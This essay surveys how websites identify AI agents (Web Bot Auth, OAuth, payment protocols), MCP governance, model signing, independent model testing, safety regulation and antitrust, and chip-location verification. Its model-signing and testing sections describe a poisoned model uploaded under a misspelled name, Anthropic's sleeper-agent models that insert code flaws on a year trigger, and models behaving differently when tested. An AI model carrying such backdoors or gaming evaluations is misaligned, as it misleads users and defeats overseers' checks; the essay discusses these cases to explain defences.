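Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find the best return flight to New York, and the agent visits an airline's website from a computer in a data centre. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* contrasts this kind of agent with an AI crawler like OpenAI's GPTBot, which does one repetitive job, fetching and indexing information, for the company that runs it. Many people may use the same agent, so the airline needs to know both which company runs it and which customer sent it.

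Website owners used to identify bots by their internet addresses and by the user agent string, a line of text in which a program gives its name. Neither works well now, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), because any program can copy the text, and cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them. By September 2026, more than half the traffic to websites on Cloudflare's network was automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

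Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address.
3. The airline, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the key and verifies the signature.
4. The airline treats the address as the agent's name, which it can log, limit or block.

In simplified form,

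signature = Sign(operator's private key, [airline's domain, address of the key, start time, expiry time])

The operator needs neither a certificate authority's approval nor an agreement with the airline. But the airline learns only that somebody with the right key signed the request. Meunier and Major (2026) warn in the current draft of the protocol, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, that a valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A dishonest operator can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up another. The protocol is for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

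Anyone who intercepts a signature that covers only the airline's domain can reuse it on any page of the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. There is no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can delete it from the published address, but a website that saves a copy for a day may accept the thief's requests until that copy expires.

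Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025 and was using it in its verified bots programme by July. The IETF chartered a working group in October and adopted the draft in September 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's agent service sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and, as Rijo reports, still advises website owners to rely mainly on address checks.

### Whom the agent is acting for

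Web Bot Auth identifies an agent's operator but not the customer using it. If the agent books the wrong flight and the customer disputes the charge, the airline may have no record of what the customer asked for. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) lists disputed orders and stolen passwords among the costs that Cloudflare says fall on websites. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes that websites should be able to recognise customers who use agents and hold them responsible, as they could if those customers had visited in person.

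Cloudflare already offers a partial remedy, a hashed user ID that lets a website block one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. The effect on privacy depends on what goes into the hash. An operator could compute

identifier = H(secret key, user's account, website)

so that the airline sees the same identifier on each visit, but cannot match it with the one a clinic sees. If the operator left out the website's name, the airline and the clinic could compare records.

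OAuth, an open standard that many websites use, provides stronger evidence of permission. The agent sends its user to the airline's login page, where he approves specific actions, such as booking seats but not changing his password. The airline then gives the agent a token that records the permission and expires after a set time. The agent never sees his password. Since 2020, an extension has allowed a token to name both the user and the agent acting for him.

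This works well when he has an account with the airline, but it becomes harder when his agent passes the payment to a second agent, which asks a third to find a hotel. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants discussed agents' identity in two working groups and an exploratory session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. She asks what identifying an agent would reveal about the person behind it. The airline needs to know that someone will pay, but it may not need his name while he is only comparing fares.

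Payment companies have moved faster. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Cloudflare helped to launch in October 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025), both use Web Bot Auth to recognise agents. The schemes help shops tell approved agents from malicious bots (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*). The signature format is open, but Visa and Mastercard decide which agents to approve.

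Google introduced a competing design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It adds mandates, which are signed records of what a customer authorised. One kind lists the exact items and price, so a bank could check a charge for two business-class seats against a mandate for one economy seat. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched their own protocol the same month. An agent developer may have to support several of these schemes, duplication that a common standard is supposed to prevent.

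A website can refuse an agent that has proved its identity. PPC Land reported that Amazon and Shopify, which together accounted for more than half of American online retail, blocked AI agents to protect their advertising businesses and customer relationships. Shopify supports Web Bot Auth, but a shop can use an agent's signature to block it as easily as to admit it.

### An open protocol with few gatekeepers

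Agent Community, a website for agent developers, praises the protocol but objects that Cloudflare's approval programme is "centralized and curated". Although anyone can sign requests, developers must apply to Cloudflare for "Verified Bot" or "Signed Agent" status. Website owners can set their own rules, but a small shop will probably accept whatever its provider recommends.

Cloudflare also has a growing business serving both websites and the people whose agents visit them. It runs a system that lets websites charge crawlers. Fortune (2026) described its new identity service, which gives users a permanent web address that their agents can present to shops and a digital wallet that the agents can pay from. Users can choose to remain pseudonymous. Cloudflare therefore helps write the protocol, checks the signatures, approves the agents and sells them an identity, which is considerable vertical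 integration on top of an open standard.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* that Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft were developing PACT, a protocol for recognising legitimate traffic without tracking people. Search Engine Journal expected PACT to reduce the need for CAPTCHA puzzles and forced logins, but to give Cloudflare more control over the infrastructure that agents use. In November, Cloudflare announced a coalition to take its ideas on delegation to standards bodies, though Rijo noted that the company had not named the members.

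When a browser maker stops trusting a certificate authority, websites can buy certificates from another one. An agent developer whom Cloudflare rejects has no such alternative, because the websites have already chosen Cloudflare. Published criteria and an independent appeal would make developers less dependent on Cloudflare. A list of agents maintained by several companies would also help, with each website free to make exceptions to it.

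The US government has so far left these choices to industry. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, consists of voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols and research into authentication. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) invited comment on a related project about how companies should identify agents and what information should accompany each one. According to Biometric Update, the project would examine ways to trace an agent's action to the person who delegated it.

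That work would help a bank manage its own agents, but the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources. An airline has to deal with such agents all day. In August, after reading the public comments, NIST advised developers to build on existing identity standards, since many of the problems were decades old.

### The Model Context Protocol

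An agent also needs a way to use other companies' services. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for this. A calendar company can build one MCP server, and any compatible AI application can use it to look up or add appointments. MCP connects the application to the server but does not establish that either is trustworthy.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Model Context Protocol (2025) reported 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits and 10,000 active servers. The fund's governing board controls budgets and admits members and projects. The engineers who already maintained MCP keep their authority over its design, so the transfer changed little in daily work. Its main value is that Anthropic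 can no longer simply take the project back or change its ownership, which matters to competitors deciding whether to depend on MCP.

In *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue that open protocols can stop large companies from locking in users. They expect that as AI models become more alike, companies will compete on context, meaning the conversations, files and preferences that make an assistant useful to a particular person. Someone who has spent two years teaching an assistant about her work will hesitate to start again elsewhere. If any assistant can reach the same files through MCP, she has less to lose by switching.

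Moure and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough. MCP can reach only what a service makes available, and the service's owner can withdraw access. They cite restrictions at Reddit, Twitter and Slack, and note that OpenAI did not let other developers read ChatGPT's memories of a user even if the user consented. Email and the web also run on open protocols, yet Google became the leading provider of both email and browsers.

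They therefore want the largest platforms to give authorised developers free access to a user's data with the user's consent. Their model is European open banking, in which financial firms need a licence before they can access customers' accounts. Such access would weaken the platforms' control over the data, but somebody would have to license the developers. A public regulator seems a better candidate than the platforms, which would be judging their own competitors.

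The argument is strongest where lock-in comes from data that users can take with them. It is weaker for the airline, whose problem is deciding which signatures to trust.

### What a signed model proves

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered an open AI model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered most other questions normally. The company uploaded the altered model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a misspelling of the original developer's name. Anyone who downloaded this copy by mistake would have had trouble noticing. Hugging Face disabled it after Mithril revealed the experiment.

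A signature from the original developer makes that kind of substitution easy to detect. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation body, published a specification for model signing in 2025. A model usually consists of several files, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its settings and the table it uses to divide text into pieces. The signing software hashes each file and signs the list:

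manifest = [(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))]

signature = Sign(developer's private key, manifest)

The user's software checks that the signature came from the expected developer, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes in the signed manifest. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and changing a single weight would change the hash. The manifest covers every file in the collection, so the check would also catch an attacker who replaced the settings but left the weights alone.

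The specification lets developers sign with their own keys, with company certificates or through Sigstore, a free service for signing software. With Sigstore, a developer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. A public transparency log records the signature. The developer has no long-lived key to lose, but someone who takes over the account can sign in the developer's name. An open signing system can therefore depend on a few identity providers, as agents do, but here a developer who distrusts those providers can sign with a key or company certificate instead.

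In March 2025, NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue. A signature protects only users whose software checks it and who know whose signature to expect. If the software accepts any valid signature, someone with an account name that misspells the publisher's can sign an altered model, and it will pass the check.

Signing a model also does not verify how it behaves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. If Anthropic had signed such a model, every hash would have matched, because the signed weights would already have contained the flaw.

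People who use a model through a website never receive its files, so they cannot check a signature on them. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the answers from 31 commercial services with those from Meta's published Llama models. The answers from 11 services differed statistically from those of the original models. Some of the differences may have come from compressing the models to save money. The test can detect a change but cannot identify what changed or why.

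Attestation offers more direct evidence. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using a secure enclave to run a model that scores research proposals. For each proposal, the system would sign a record of the original file, the text the model received, the model and scoring rules, and the result. An auditor acting for a rejected applicant could then confirm that the agency used the declared model on the right document. Bicakci states that the record would not show whether the score was fair. The system would also have the enclave's weaknesses, including the risk that someone steals the attestation key.

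### Who tests the models

A model's developer is in the best position to test whether the model is dangerous, since its staff can examine the weights, training data and early versions. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, because it could delay a product on which the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

Shared tools make some outside evaluations repeatable. The UK's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024, so a university can run the same test as a developer and compare the scores. But a public test may end up in a model's training data, which inflates the score. Test writers can keep some questions secret to avoid this, but outsiders then have to trust the writers.

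Competitors can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each had the expertise to find problems and a commercial reason to look hard. But the tests required both companies' agreement.

Outside evaluators have fewer conflicts of interest, but they depend on the developer for access. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it non-public information. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. Readers could not rule out that OpenAI changed the findings, although the approval requirement does not show that it did.

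Fathom's *The Missing Layer* describes a market with no standard way to vet evaluators, no shared definition of independence and no legal protection for people who test models without a developer's support. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being purely independent was "nearly impossible right now". Fathom supports laws to create independent verification organisations, which would test AI systems against goals set by a government. It reports that bills to create them had advanced in Virginia and Connecticut.

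Who pays an auditor can matter a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat ordinarily chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, but the auditors' incentives are similar.

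Technology can help with access. Bicakci describes attestable audits, in which a safety test runs inside a secure enclave. The evaluator never gets a copy of the weights, and the developer can't alter the result. If the public release carries a signature, anyone with the files can also check that

H(weights tested) = H(weights released)

That would prevent a company from submitting one model for testing and selling another. It would not help if the test was poor, or if the model recognised the test and behaved differently as a result.

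American rules for this work remain voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They include protecting the systems that monitor agents, keeping evidence, and notifying the government when an agent breaks through its controls without being told to. A company that follows them still collects the evidence about its own failures. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by asking companies with the most capable models to use independent evaluators, but it allows exceptions and signing it is optional.

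### Compulsory testing and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that American law require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

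Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can gain from expensive rules because they can spread the cost over a larger budget. If testing one model costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to a training budget of $1 billion, but 25% to one of $20 million.

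A threshold answers much of this objection, because a law that covers only models near the frontier will probably exempt the company with $20 million. The waiting period would also apply to whichever company has the strongest model, which is sometimes Anthropic. Sacks's charge is stronger on the choice of evaluators. If the largest companies help decide who may test models and what counts as passing, they will influence a trust list for their own industry. Assigning evaluators at random and funding them centrally, as in Gujarat, would make that harder.

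The legislation would have another effect that its critics rarely discuss, because it would let competitors slow down together without making an agreement.

### Why cooperation on safety can break antitrust law

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. If two airlines agreed to delay their new planes, customers would lose the benefit of competition, and an agreement between AI companies to delay new models could have the same effect. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

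On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers will need more than similar public statements, because courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement. But even a weak case may discourage cooperation, because lawyers will advise engineers to avoid conversations that could become evidence.

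The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share. Companies can publish safety tests or warn competitors about security flaws and still compete freely, but agreeing on release dates restricts competition. Working through a standards body can also create antitrust risk. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipe. The proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association's role in writing building codes did not protect the manufacturers from an antitrust claim. A coalition that sets rules for AI agents or evaluators would face similar risks if its members used the rules to exclude a rival.

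Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The two federal antitrust agencies set a useful precedent in 2014, when they announced that companies could normally share information about cyberattacks without breaking the law.

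Guidance only indicates what the agencies are likely to do, so private customers can still sue. A law that required every frontier developer to wait 60 days would give companies more protection, because each would be obeying the government rather than its competitors. The companies may also lobby for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government, whether they are sincere campaigns for safety or self-interested attempts at regulatory capture.

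### Checking a rival state's chips

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would want to check the other's data centres, but neither would accept a report from a chip whose keys belonged to a company in the other country. NVIDIA could certify a false attestation if the American government forced it to, and Huawei could do the same for China. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in chips made for China. NVIDIA denied there were any, but China had no easy way to be sure.

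NVIDIA has since developed software that helps its customers confirm where their chips are. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimates location from the time a chip takes to exchange messages with NVIDIA's servers. No message travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives after t seconds, the distance to the chip is at most

d = (300,000 km per second × t) ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Its owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

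NVIDIA's software could help show that a chip sold to Singapore had stayed there, provided nobody had copied the chip's key. But installing it is optional, so a smuggler can leave it out. NVIDIA said it planned to publish the source code for the part that runs on customers' machines, which would let customers see what data the software sends. The company still runs the servers and issues the chips' keys. A chip's location also does not reveal what it is computing.

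In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose placing a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that shows signs of tampering. This processor would monitor how people used the chip and confirm that they followed agreed rules, without revealing the model or its data. The whole design would be open source so that both governments could study it.

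Arms control offers a partial way to check that the finished devices match the published design. From 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway jointly developed equipment for checking nuclear warheads that would confirm whether an object matched its description without displaying the secret measurements. Inspectors in such a system can choose some devices at random to take apart and leave the rest for use. If a country supplies 20 devices and the inspectors open ten, the chance that two tampered devices both escape is

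(10/20) × (9/19) ≈ 0.24, or 24%

With five tampered devices, the chance that all of them escape detection falls to under 2%. A single tampered device still has an even chance of escaping, so this method is better at exposing large-scale cheating than at catching one carefully placed device.

NVIDIA's software has an advantage because it already exists, whereas nobody has used the open designs on a large scale. Data centres also hold millions of chips without such a processor. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) therefore consider separate monitoring devices that technicians could attach to existing chips, along with interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can reveal hidden data centres whose chips have no monitoring devices.
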